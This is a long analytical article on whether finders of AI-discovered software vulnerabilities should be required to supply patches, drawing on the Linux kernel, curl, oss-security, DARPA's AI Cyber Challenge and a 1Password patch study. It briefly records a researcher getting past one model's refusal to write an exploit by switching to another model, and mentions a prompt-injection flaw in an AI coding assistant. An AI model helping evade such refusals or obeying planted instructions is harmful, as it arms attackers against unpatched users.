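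The dates don't support crediting the compulsory fix for the flood of AI-driven fixes that Torvalds described on 9 August. The procedure was then at most about six weeks old, and Tarreau had been asking reporters for fixes only since the spring. In April, Anthropic launched Mythos, a model that finds software flaws, and The Register, which Slashdot quotes, treats that launch as the start of the surge. Better models, more users and the new rules all arrived within a few months, so nobody can separate the effect of the rules from the rest. Comparing how many reports came with a tested fix before and after the rules changed would help, but the figures Tarreau gave in April cover only the number of reports.

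More patches also mean more reviewing. Lorenzo Stoakes, an Arm software engineer who works on the kernel's memory management, announced in November that he would mostly stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. He blamed the volume of "AI-generated series" (sets of related patches), and told The Register that they had gone from arriving weekly to arriving daily to making up "half of what I see in review". Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as saying "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much".

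Stoakes's complaint covers any AI-generated series, which could include new features and tidying as well as bug fixes, and he did not blame the rule. But it shows how a duty to send patches may burden maintainers. A maintainer can dismiss a weak bug report after trying the reproducer, but reviewing a patch takes someone who knows the surrounding code, and the kernel has few such people for memory management. Kernel developers have begun using Meta's AI to help with code reviews too, according to Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*.

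The kernel can absorb the extra work better than most projects. In coverage reposted by skybrian, Kroah-Hartman said that "for the kernel, we can handle it", because its team is large and spread out, but that open-source projects in general need help. If AI patches are taking up reviewers' time even at the kernel, a rule that produces more of them could overwhelm a project with two maintainers.

### The "Assisted-by" tag and the missing count of regressions

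For most of 2026, the kernel's developers asked contributors to mark patches written with AI help. The original "Assisted-by" tag named the tool and the model version. Brauner complained that this gave software companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. On 1 July, his patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) reduced the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". In the discussion of the patch, Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches.

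In October, Levin proposed dropping the tag requirement. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate, excluding merges, had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed that far more had involved AI. Many contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out on purpose. Kroah-Hartman, who had supported the tag, now wanted it gone. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, objected that clear expectations are useful even if some people ignore them. Torvalds replied that what counts is whether developers understand their code, and that he would not make "stupid rules" against using tools.

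Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reported on 17 October that the maintainers had decided contributors no longer have to declare AI use. By 8 November, the instructions for AI assistants no longer included the section on the tag, but they still required assistants to write a fix.

The tag's failure suggests that AI tools may not follow a rule that exists only in documentation. Tarreau found in May that the tools mostly followed the documents, but in July a developer on the mailing list asked whether anyone had tried to understand why the attribution instructions did not work. The demand for a fix should be easier to enforce, because a maintainer can see at once whether a report includes a patch but cannot see whether a language model wrote it. It is almost as hard to tell whether the assistant built and tested the patch as it is to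 tell who wrote it.

Dropping the tag also makes it harder to tell whether AI-assisted fixes cause regressions. Linuxiac and Slashdot mention no regressions in their accounts of the November candidate, but this is weak evidence because a regression can take months to surface and Torvalds had not identified which fixes came from AI. Kroah-Hartman's experiment doesn't settle the question either, because he counted errors before review, which is meant to catch them.

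The kernel's own records could support a rough count of how often AI-assisted commits introduce bugs. Every "Fixes" tag identifies the commit that introduced a bug, so a researcher could check how often later fixes trace back to the roughly 1,850 commits in Linux 7.3 with an "Assisted-by" tag, compared with the release's other commits. The comparison would be flawed, because some untagged commits are also AI-assisted, and people who label their patches honestly may also test them more carefully. Releases after Linux 7.3 will have fewer of these labels to work from.

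## Objections from curl and the oss-security mailing list

The kernel's rule is based on the assumption that a report with a fix takes maintainers less work to handle than one without. Daniel Stenberg of curl has published enough about the reports his project receives to test that assumption. He wants patches too, but his account suggests they would remove only a small part of the work. In spring 2026, maintainers on the oss-security mailing list argued mainly about time, because someone else may find a flaw while the first finder keeps it quiet.

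### What people report to curl

From April 2019 to January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. Stenberg says it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years over 15% of submissions described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, as people sent in flaws that a language model had made up. One report, which Stenberg later showed in a talk, described a crash in a function that doesn't exist and included a fabricated debugging session.

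He ended the rewards on 31 January to remove the incentive to invent flaws. He also complained that many reporters were willing to argue at length that a finding was important "but not to write a fix".

The invented reports largely stopped, though better models may be as much the reason as the end of bounty payments. According to a summary of Stenberg (2026), *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of reports confirmed was back at 15 to 16% by April, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day in May, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

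Many good reports still don't concern security. Stenberg says about 43% of reports described "just a bug" for most of 2026. If the confirmed share stayed near its April level, a little under 60% of reports called for a change to the code. The rest presumably described documented behaviour, repeated an earlier report or were mistaken.

The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. Customers with paid support contracts kept their service, but no company bought a contract to get around the pause, according to Stenberg (2026).

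### How much work a patch saves

In his October talk, Stenberg said the reports were "easy to generate" and "hard to process", and that they "rarely contain fixes". In a guide for reporters, he asks for a patch, even one that gets only 80% of the way, because it helps the team understand the problem and "reduces the load".

But writing the patch is only one of the tasks he lists for each report. Somebody also has to verify the claim, judge its importance, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss everything with the reporter and the rest of the team. His estimate of hours to days covers only the judging, and the fix is usually quick.

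Suppose maintainers receive ten reports that each take eight hours to judge, and six of them need a two-hour fix. The maintainers would spend 80 hours judging and 12 hours fixing, so even perfect patches would save at most 13% of their time. If judging each report took one hour and each fix took eight, perfect patches could save 48 of the 58 hours. These figures are invented, but by Stenberg's description, curl is much closer to the first case.

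He also quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, before any fixes. The half-hour is an assumption, and it is shorter than Stenberg's own estimate.

curl's maintainers could judge the usefulness of AI-written patches after they enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's models scan important open-source projects. On 5 November the service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers and, in many cases, patches. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them as vulnerabilities, all at the lowest severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the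 vulnerability it described.

Some of the patches were almost exactly what the maintainers needed. More often, someone still had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. A rule requiring a patch for every finding would have added patches for the four findings that needed none, and reviewers would have had to spot the harmful one.

The same batch does not fully fit Stenberg's claim that fixes are quick. When he wrote about it, his team had made an initial assessment of all 45 findings, but 11 of the 41 real problems were still unfixed. These may have been too minor to be urgent, but a good patch for each would still have reduced the backlog.

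Patches would have helped much less a year earlier. In October 2025 the curl team finished working through 809 possible problems reported by two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. If each report had come with a patch, nearly 700 of them would have fixed nothing. As reports become more accurate, maintainers spend a larger share of their work on repairs, and requiring a patch becomes more useful.

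### Where fixing takes longer

Other maintainers do find repair a heavy burden. Kubernetes was starting to fall behind on fixes in April. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage. He received about 20 vulnerability reports in the project's first ten years, then over 40 in one month of summer 2026. Willison (2026) quotes him in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit* as saying that about 75% contained something that needed attention. Triage and fixes took "a huge amount" of his time, even though he used AI tools for both.

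Craig-Wood can already ask an AI tool for a fix, so an untested draft from the finder's tool would save him little more than typing the request. A draft that the finder had tested and could explain would help him more. This is a reason to include testing in any requirement to attempt a patch, and to judge the requirement by how much checking it saves the maintainer.

In other cases, most of the delay comes before or after the repair. In August 2026 the security company Wiz used AI models to find vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other websites. A timeline reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that Wiz reported them on 24 August. The PHP team acknowledged the reports and began work on a fix on 21 September, and released it on 21 October. A patch from Wiz might have shortened the month between starting the fix and releasing it, but would not have shortened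 the four weeks before the team responded.

By contrast, a researcher at Anthropic reported the worst curl flaw of 2026 on 15 September, and the curl team confirmed it within hours but didn't release the fix until 14 October. The team had shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six, but decided not to go faster for fear of introducing new mistakes. A ready-made patch could have saved some work during those four weeks, but the team would still have had to test and prepare the release, which also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

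Patches have one practical advantage over written reports: a project can test them automatically. Stenberg wrote in January that nobody at curl needed to spend time on a proposed code change until it had passed about 200 automated jobs. He has no comparable filter for written vulnerability reports. Markus Klyver (2026) complained on oss-security in May that AI-written "fixes" were ruining projects such as curl and FFmpeg. Yet Stenberg had said in January that curl had no such trouble with proposed changes, and in October he still described the flood as limited to vulnerability reports.

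Curl can now make more use of that filter because, since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. A finder can send a patch for one of these flaws straight through the public tests. Under the old private process, doing so would have revealed the flaw. But the tests don't show whether the flaw matters, and Stenberg (2026) insists that a human approve everything that enters curl.

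In its guide for researchers, *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, asks them to provide a proposed patch "wherever possible". This rule is softer than the kernel's and fits curl's experience reasonably well, since the project welcomes patches but a report without one can still be valuable.

### Embargoes under load

The debate on oss-security began on 28 April with a message from Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find the same flaws, and to give up on embargoes for them.

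Lucas Holt (2026), who works on the small operating system MidnightBSD, raised the case of projects that people maintain as a hobby. If somebody publishes a flaw in the middle of the day, a maintainer with another job can't fix it until the evening. Holt didn't expect 90 days' notice, but said a few days would help. He thought anyone who went public without that notice should at least use their AI to include a possible patch, and not "just drop work on a random person".

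Holt's demand is narrower than a general duty to attempt a patch, because he directed it at people who publish a flaw without giving the maintainer time to respond. He also said he would need time to test a fix before releasing it, even if he had used AI to write it.

Brian May (2026) replied that simple patches that look good can hide serious security problems, and cited Debian's 2006 change to the encryption library OpenSSL. The hobby maintainers who most need a patch are also likely to have the least time to examine it. Greg Dahlman (2026) doubted that AI-written patches were good enough. He said that even on simple benchmarks, models produced code that was both correct and secure only about half the time. His figure is a poor guide to how often AI patches fail now, because models have improved since April and repairing one known flaw is a different task from writing a whole program securely.

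In his reply, Stanley (2026) agreed with Holt about including a patch, but said that his own projects had a different problem. They already allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, and handling so many reports in private was causing accidents, with information getting out before the fix was ready or before Linux distributions had received enough warning. He said that many more people could help with the reports if his team made them public immediately.

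Dahlman thought ending embargoes would make matters worse because the work would remain and developers would have to keep dropping other tasks to deal with newly public flaws. Stenberg concedes that curl's switch to public reports doesn't reduce the work each report takes, but he hopes more people will share it.

Stanley also warned that companies that run language models may train them on what users type, so a maintainer who asks a public AI service for a fix might leak an embargoed flaw to its later users. He suggested that nobody should use AI to write patches during an embargo. But a finder's agent has usually already given the service the flaw, so asking for a patch reveals little more. Dahlman added that private reports to the lists he had in mind stay secret for at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a new model. Stanley's colleagues estimated that lag at around six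 months.

### What a day's delay costs

The case against waiting for a patch is stronger when somebody else is likely to find the flaw. In May, Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs reported to the project were reported more than once. He was replying to Clemens Lang, who had described several independent groups reporting the same flaw during its embargo. The kernel team had also reported same-day duplicates, which led to its rule that AI-found bugs count as public.

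Willy Tarreau had expressed the same view on oss-security before he wrote that rule. He wrote that "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem (Tarreau, 2026). He thought persistence mattered more than the strength of the model, since a determined attacker can run a small model many times.

Some flaws are harder to find again. Dahlman contrasted a flaw that a small model can find on a home computer with one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. Holt expected people to scan popular projects far more often than small ones. Some of Stanley's colleagues argued that enough time and money will uncover any flaw, so the mere possibility of finding one again proves little.

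The risk of delaying a report depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose other people find a flaw once every 30 days on average, at random times. The chance that somebody else finds it is then about 0.1% within an hour, 3% within a day and 21% within a week. Most of those people may be honest, but a single attacker could exploit the flaw. An agent that drafts a patch in an hour therefore adds almost no risk, but an operator who leaves the finding in a queue for a week until the agent can work on it adds a good deal.

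This risk could still be worth taking if the patch saved enough time. If the operator spends two days on a patch that lets the maintainers release three days sooner, users are protected a day earlier. But the patch doesn't protect users any sooner if the project was going to release the fix on a fixed date anyway. Curl normally publishes a release every eight weeks, so saving two days on a minor flaw rarely changes when users can install the fix.

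Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out that the work of keeping a flaw secret can also delay the patch, and suggested treating a duplicate report as a reason to end the embargo. He was answering someone who wrote from the address of a company called ROI AI and argued that public reports put maintainers under pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer suspected that he was debating a marketing bot. The objection to public reports is still reasonable, and Stenberg accepts that curl's public process gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws.

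### What attackers can learn from a patch

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch, as Project Zero has long warned. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. In a passage Willison quotes, he says that within about ten minutes of developers sharing a security patch for discussion, his website was receiving requests that tried the same type of attack. Such discussions normally take a few days, and the release follows a week or two later.

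Madhavapeddy concluded that automated watchers were reading public code, but the timing of one set of requests is only suggestive, because websites receive speculative attacks all the time. His own experiment is better evidence. He gave his agents a rough idea of the flaw, and they found a way to exploit it. He had to switch to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused. Schneier (2026) quotes him in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* as saying he could have been using the exploit "well before the public patch was available".

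A rule that requires a patch therefore has to specify where the finder should send it. A patch for a privately reported flaw should go through the same private channel as the report.

Incomplete patches are also riskier now. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" immediately looks for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Attackers can do the same. He handles minor flaws in public partly to get that scrutiny before the release.

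Maintainers disagree about how to protect users before a fix reaches them. Tarreau leaves unnecessary details out of his descriptions of code changes and releases the fix quickly. Bagnall argues for coordination so that everybody can install a patch at the same time, which he says matters more because language models make it easier to turn a patch into an attack. He suggests that the best process depends on the software. His colleagues' workstations update curl without anyone noticing, but some of those colleagues seem to work full-time on planning upgrades of the cloud software OpenStack.

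### Sending the report first

Supporters of a patch duty can reply that an agent may need only minutes to draft a fix. That is plausible for a missing check in a small program, but less so for software that takes hours to build and test, or for an operator with thousands of findings waiting. A time limit on the attempt would deal with both cases if the operator had to send the report when time ran out.

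The rule could also exempt urgent flaws, but someone would have to decide which ones are urgent before the maintainers had seen them. Finders judge this poorly. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem reported to curl. An exemption based on the finder's own rating would probably cover far too many flaws, although the only harm would be more reports without a patch.

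A simpler rule would let every private report go first and require the patch within a few days. The operator could then drop the patch if the maintainers rejected the finding. The operator and the maintainers might write fixes at the same time, but the operator could reduce that risk by saying that a patch was coming. In the PHP case, Wiz could have sent a patch more than three weeks after its report and still been ahead of the team's first response. At curl, where the maintainers confirmed the serious flaw within hours, a patch sent the next day would still have arrived four weeks before the release.

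Holt's request is strongest when the report is public from the start, as it is under the kernel's rule, because sending the patch later makes less sense then. A finder who won't give the maintainer a few days in private can at least spend an hour trying to write and test a fix before publishing.

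## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: a contest that rewarded patches as well as discoveries

In August 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, announced the winners of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source software for vulnerabilities and tried to repair them. Unlike the Linux kernel's developers, who use a rule to try to get patches, DARPA offered a reward. A system could report a flaw without a patch, but a patch was worth three times as many points as proof that the flaw existed.

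### The task

Forty-two teams entered the contest and seven reached the final. Each finalist's system combined language models with older techniques such as fuzzing. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the organisers' database and all seven teams' code. The systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 copies of real projects written in C or Java, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

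The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in the copies, most of them modelled on past flaws. In some tasks a system had to search a whole project, and in others only a set of recent changes. A system could also score by finding a flaw that nobody had planted, provided it could use that flaw to crash the program.

The teams could not help their systems once the round began, because DARPA cut off their access. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, recalls a strict ban on human interaction.

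### How the scoring worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) made a working proof of concept worth 2 points and a patch worth 6. Both values fell steadily during a task, to half at the deadline. A system could also pair a patch with the proof of concept it was meant to stop, gaining half their combined points if the pairing was correct and losing the same amount if it was wrong. Systems could earn smaller amounts by judging whether automated warnings about the code were true. Zhang and colleagues explain that the weights reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would save, or waste if it was wrong.

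DARPA then multiplied the total for each task by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the system's submissions that were right. A system kept 94% of its points if half of its submissions were right, but only 34% if a tenth were.

Suppose a task lasts 12 hours and a system proves one flaw after three hours. Three quarters of the time remains, so the proof earns 87.5% of its 2 points, or 1.75. Three hours later the system submits a correct patch, which earns 75% of 6 points, or 4.5. Pairing the proof with the patch adds half their combined score, or about 3.1. All three submissions are correct, so the system keeps the full 9.4 points, compared with 1.75 if it had stopped at the proof.

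If the patch doesn't work, it earns nothing, and the wrong pairing halves the value of the proof to 0.875 points. Only one of the three submissions is right, so the accuracy factor is 0.80 and the final score is 0.70. A failed patch therefore loses the team about one point, while a successful one gains 7.6. On these numbers, a team should submit any patch with more than about a one-in-eight chance of being right. A maintainer who had to review eight patches to find one good one would probably stop reading them.

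*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, says false submissions significantly lowered the score. Repeated failures did, but in the example, a single failed patch that the system hadn't paired with anything would have lowered it by only about a tenth of a point.

DARPA made up for this leniency by testing the patches thoroughly. A patch had to build and pass the available functional tests, some of which the organisers had written. It also had to stop every known way of triggering the flaw, including those that rival teams had found. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) describes this as an incentive to fix the root cause, since a patch that blocks only one input will often let a rival's input through. DARPA also banned sham repairs, such as stopping a program from freeing the same memory twice by deleting every instruction that frees memory. People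 also reviewed the patches after the round.

A patch that failed the functional tests earned no points but did not lower the accuracy factor. DARPA reasoned that developers normally revise a patch after a failed test.

### How the points shaped the teams' choices

These are the final scores, with the number of patches that counted towards each team's accuracy, from Zhang and colleagues:

| Team | Points for proofs | Patches counted | Share right | Points for patches | Final score |
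|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 37 | 84% | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 24 | 79% | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 63 | 32% | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 60 | 23% | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 11 | 100% | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 4 | 75% | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 3 | 33% | 4.9 | 9.6 |

A team could not win by finding flaws alone. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth, because a bug in its own software stopped it from submitting most of its patches. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, got more than three quarters of its points from patches and pairings. It had built eight patch-writing agents that used different methods, so that if one failed, another could take over.

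The teams also took different amounts of risk. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and held patches back for at least an hour while it looked for a better set. The organisers accepted all 11 of its patches. Theori submitted far more, and although only about a third were right, it earned nearly twice as many patch points as Shellphish. But Theori probably regretted some of those submissions, because its accuracy penalty was 16.3 points and it missed second place by 8.7. Second place would have earned it another $1.5 million in prize money.

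In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw before it could score for a patch. DARPA dropped this condition for the final because it had penalised systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. Three teams then let their systems patch suspected flaws without a proof, but they delayed these patches to limit the risk, which is close to the opposite of a duty to attempt a patch before reporting. Theori waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

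Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team could also use a proof of concept to break a rival's weak patch and reduce that rival's accuracy. Maintainers would benefit from having patches tested this way, but they rarely have seven teams attacking each other's fixes.

The ranking is only a rough guide to how well each strategy worked, because several systems broke down. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because a Wireshark task filled their disks with about a terabyte of compiled files. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability explains most of the gap in scores.

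### What the systems found and fixed

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, so some older accounts give lower percentages. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. The scoring doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the teams also had another year to work and better language models.

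The systems therefore found 11 planted flaws that none of them repaired. In mid-2025, the finalists' systems did not yet bear out the kernel developers' claim that an assistant able to find a bug can almost always fix it. A rule that allowed reports only with a working patch would have kept the maintainers from learning about those 11 flaws.

Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, saw evidence that finding a flaw may help a system write the patch. Writing a patch can also uncover more flaws. In the network tool shadowsocks-libev, Team Atlanta's system found that the program could read past the end of its input while checking for the word "true". Its patch also fixed the same mistake in the checks for "false" and "null", which the system had not found separately.

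The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a successful task as a proof, a patch, a judgment on a warning or a pairing, so $152 is not the cost of a patched flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Together, the systems patched 54 different flaws, 43 planted and 11 real, which works out to about $6,600 per flaw. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes the cost of searching for flaws and of seven teams repeating each other's work.

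DARPA initially counted 18 real flaws discovered and 11 patches. All the patches were for Java programs, leaving the six real flaws in C programs unpatched. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in 10 projects, with patches for 12.

### What happened to the real flaws

Before these findings went to the maintainers, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges security reviews, engaged the security company Ada Logics to check them. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues after several rounds of testing. Coordinated disclosure followed, with the usual 90-day deadline, and in several cases the maintainers were also offered the system's patch.

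Even after this filtering, some reports were of little use to maintainers. A few flaws had disappeared because the projects had changed their code since the contest. Google's OSS-Fuzz had already reported another flaw, which the project had not yet fixed. Other findings were not what the project considered a security problem. The maintainers of Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, warn users in its documentation to expect any type of error when processing a document, so a file that merely triggers an error is not a vulnerability there. A correct patch would not have made such a report more urgent. Woeste suggests that systems check a project's documentation before reporting anything.

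The published accounts don't include the number of patches that maintainers adopted. The best individual case is a real flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, that could make it get caught in a loop while reading a document's page structure. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta's system wrote a patch that matched the one the project later adopted, apart from a blank line. Someone had suggested the adopted patch to the project during the contest's evaluation period, but Kim and colleagues could not establish whether it came from their system.

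### How many patches were right

PatchIsland, the part of Team Atlanta's system that wrote patches, submitted 42 in the final, and the organisers accepted 31. Kim and colleagues later read the patches and found that 27 of the 28 for flaws the organisers had planted were correct, compared with only 4 of the 14 for other flaws. Some of these other flaws were already in the software, and the organisers had accidentally introduced others while planting theirs.

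Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of functional tests for flaws nobody had expected. One wrong patch suppressed a crash in a data reader by catching the error and returning nothing, which left the faulty code in place. Team Atlanta had cited this kind of broad error-catching as an example of a false repair that its agents "carefully avoid".

Kim and colleagues judged 31 patches correct, the same number that the organisers accepted. This suggests that Team Atlanta's scoring patches were correct, but the result depended on human review, and the reviewers were judging their own system's work. Kim and colleagues report that PatchIsland repaired 84 of 92 flaws in a later laboratory test, but there they counted any patch that stopped the crash and passed the tests.

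Zhang and colleagues measured how much those automatic checks can miss. They gave the planted flaws to two simpler agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and one of Team Atlanta's own, running on models from early 2025. Two experts then read every patch that had passed the checks, and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57. One rejected patch made an image library draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the mistake that caused it.

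Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, but reading them took a week of expert time, or roughly 45 minutes per patch. Patches have probably become cheaper and better since then. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten newer agent configurations on 63 crashes from the final, and Zhang and colleagues cite that work as a sign of rapid progress. But even with a better agent, maintainers still have to read the patches unless the agent is reliable enough to trust without review.

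### What known answers leave out

The contest tested patches under unusually good conditions. For each planted flaw, the organisers had their own crashing inputs and a reference patch, and they could add every crash the seven competing systems found. A maintainer who receives a report usually has only one proof of concept and the project's existing tests. The result for unplanted flaws, 4 correct patches out of 14, may therefore be a better guide to everyday use than the 27 out of 28 for planted ones, though the sample is small and the models are now old.

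Some of the planted flaws were also easy to repair. A few were artificial back doors that the organisers had labelled with the word "flag", and a system only had to delete them. In general, the contest counted a flaw as a vulnerability only if it could crash the software through a supplied test program. Daybook's privacy flaw would not have counted, because it causes no crash. Systems never had to persuade a maintainer that a flaw mattered, which takes most of the time at curl.

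After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software, with up to $10,000 for each project. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They had to adapt their systems to produce reports that people could read, because the contest had required only data for a scoring program.

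By its own count, FuzzingBrain later found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and fixed 36. That is a good repair rate for real software, but it doesn't show how often maintainers used the system's patch rather than writing their own, which is what someone deciding whether to require patches would most need to know.

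## The Off-by-1 Labs experiment: 6,080 AI patches for six flaws

DARPA's contest included some flaws that a system could repair just by deleting a planted back door. In summer 2026, Off-by-1 Labs, a new research group at the password-manager company 1Password, tested AI models on real flaws chosen because they were hard to repair. About a quarter of the patches fixed the flaw without causing other problems. The group published its results on 6 August and revised its account on 26 October, after other security researchers harshly criticised the study.

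### Six flaws and two models

On 20 May, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet began the experiment reported in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* with six serious flaws in open-source software. The maintainers had already fixed all six, so the researchers could compare the AI patches with those fixes. Each fix made substantial changes to several files, functions or code paths.

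| Software | What an attacker could do | Disclosed in 2026 | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI to Java programs | Run code without logging in | 26 March | 9.8 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | Run code after logging in | 7 April | 8.8 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI assistant | Run code by planting instructions for the assistant | 23 April | 10.0 |
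| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Turn an ordinary account into full control of the machine | 29 April | 7.8 |
| Google Chrome | Escape the browser's protective sandbox, with some action by the user | 12 May | 8.3 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 12 May | 9.8 |

The flaws had to be recent because a model may have seen the fix for an older one during training. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that this exposure inflates the success rates in earlier studies.

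The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each worked in three ways: writing a single patch, revising a patch with help from an automated checker, or exploring the code freely. For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts that differed in how much information they gave the model and whether that information was true. They ran every combination 20 times, which produced 540 patches per flaw from each model and 6,480 in all. They then excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have searched for the maintainers' fix, because copying it would have made the models look better at repair than they were.

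The same two models graded the remaining 6,080 patches. The model that wrote each patch graded it in a new session, and the other model graded it too. The researchers averaged the two grades.

### Five possible outcomes

A clean fix, in the study's terms, closes every known way of exploiting the flaw and makes no erroneous change to how the program behaves. The other four classes cover patches that fall short in different ways. The shares come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the October account, and from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, which splits up the last three:

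| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw, with no other effect (clean fix) | 26.0% |
| Fixes the flaw but wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Does not fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixes the flaw but adds a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Does not fix the flaw and adds a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

The 53.9% in most of the headlines is the total for the last three classes. The second class includes patches that rejected valid input along with malicious input, as Niedermayer's two safety checks in FFmpeg did. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives a 47% success rate for patches that caused no new problems, but a figure that high must include patches from the second class.

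Clean-fix rates varied widely between the six flaws. The two models were more alike than different, and Mierczuk and colleagues warn readers not to use the study to rank them. Copy Fail illustrates the similarity. The kernel developers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, a small counting mistake that they corrected in the next commit. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that cites the paper section by section, 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches (about 32%) and 119 of 383 Claude patches (about 31%) contained the same error.

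The graders caught only 24 of those 248 patches because the researchers had told them to treat the developers' first fix as correct. If they had caught the rest, the share of patches that added a vulnerability would have risen from 4.5% to about 8%. About 40% of the Chrome patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw into another routine without removing it, and the graders also passed many of these as clean.

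Mierczuk and colleagues found these errors themselves and reported them in the paper. They also checked a sample of grades by hand and agreed with the models 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin. Some disagreements may have been minor, such as whether a change in behaviour was serious enough to matter. But with graders this unreliable, 26.0% is a rough estimate, and the known errors suggest it is too high for at least Chrome and Copy Fail.

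### Fixes that block one route

Of the patches that fixed the flaw, 37.5% were "fragile", meaning they blocked the way to a dangerous part of the program but left that part in place (Underhill, 2026, *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*).

In Spring AI, text from a user could reach a component that executes text as instructions. Both models often left the component unchanged and neutralised certain characters in the text before it got there. That stops the known attack, but another input may get past the filter. The root-cause fix was to replace the component with a restricted one that cannot carry out harmful instructions.

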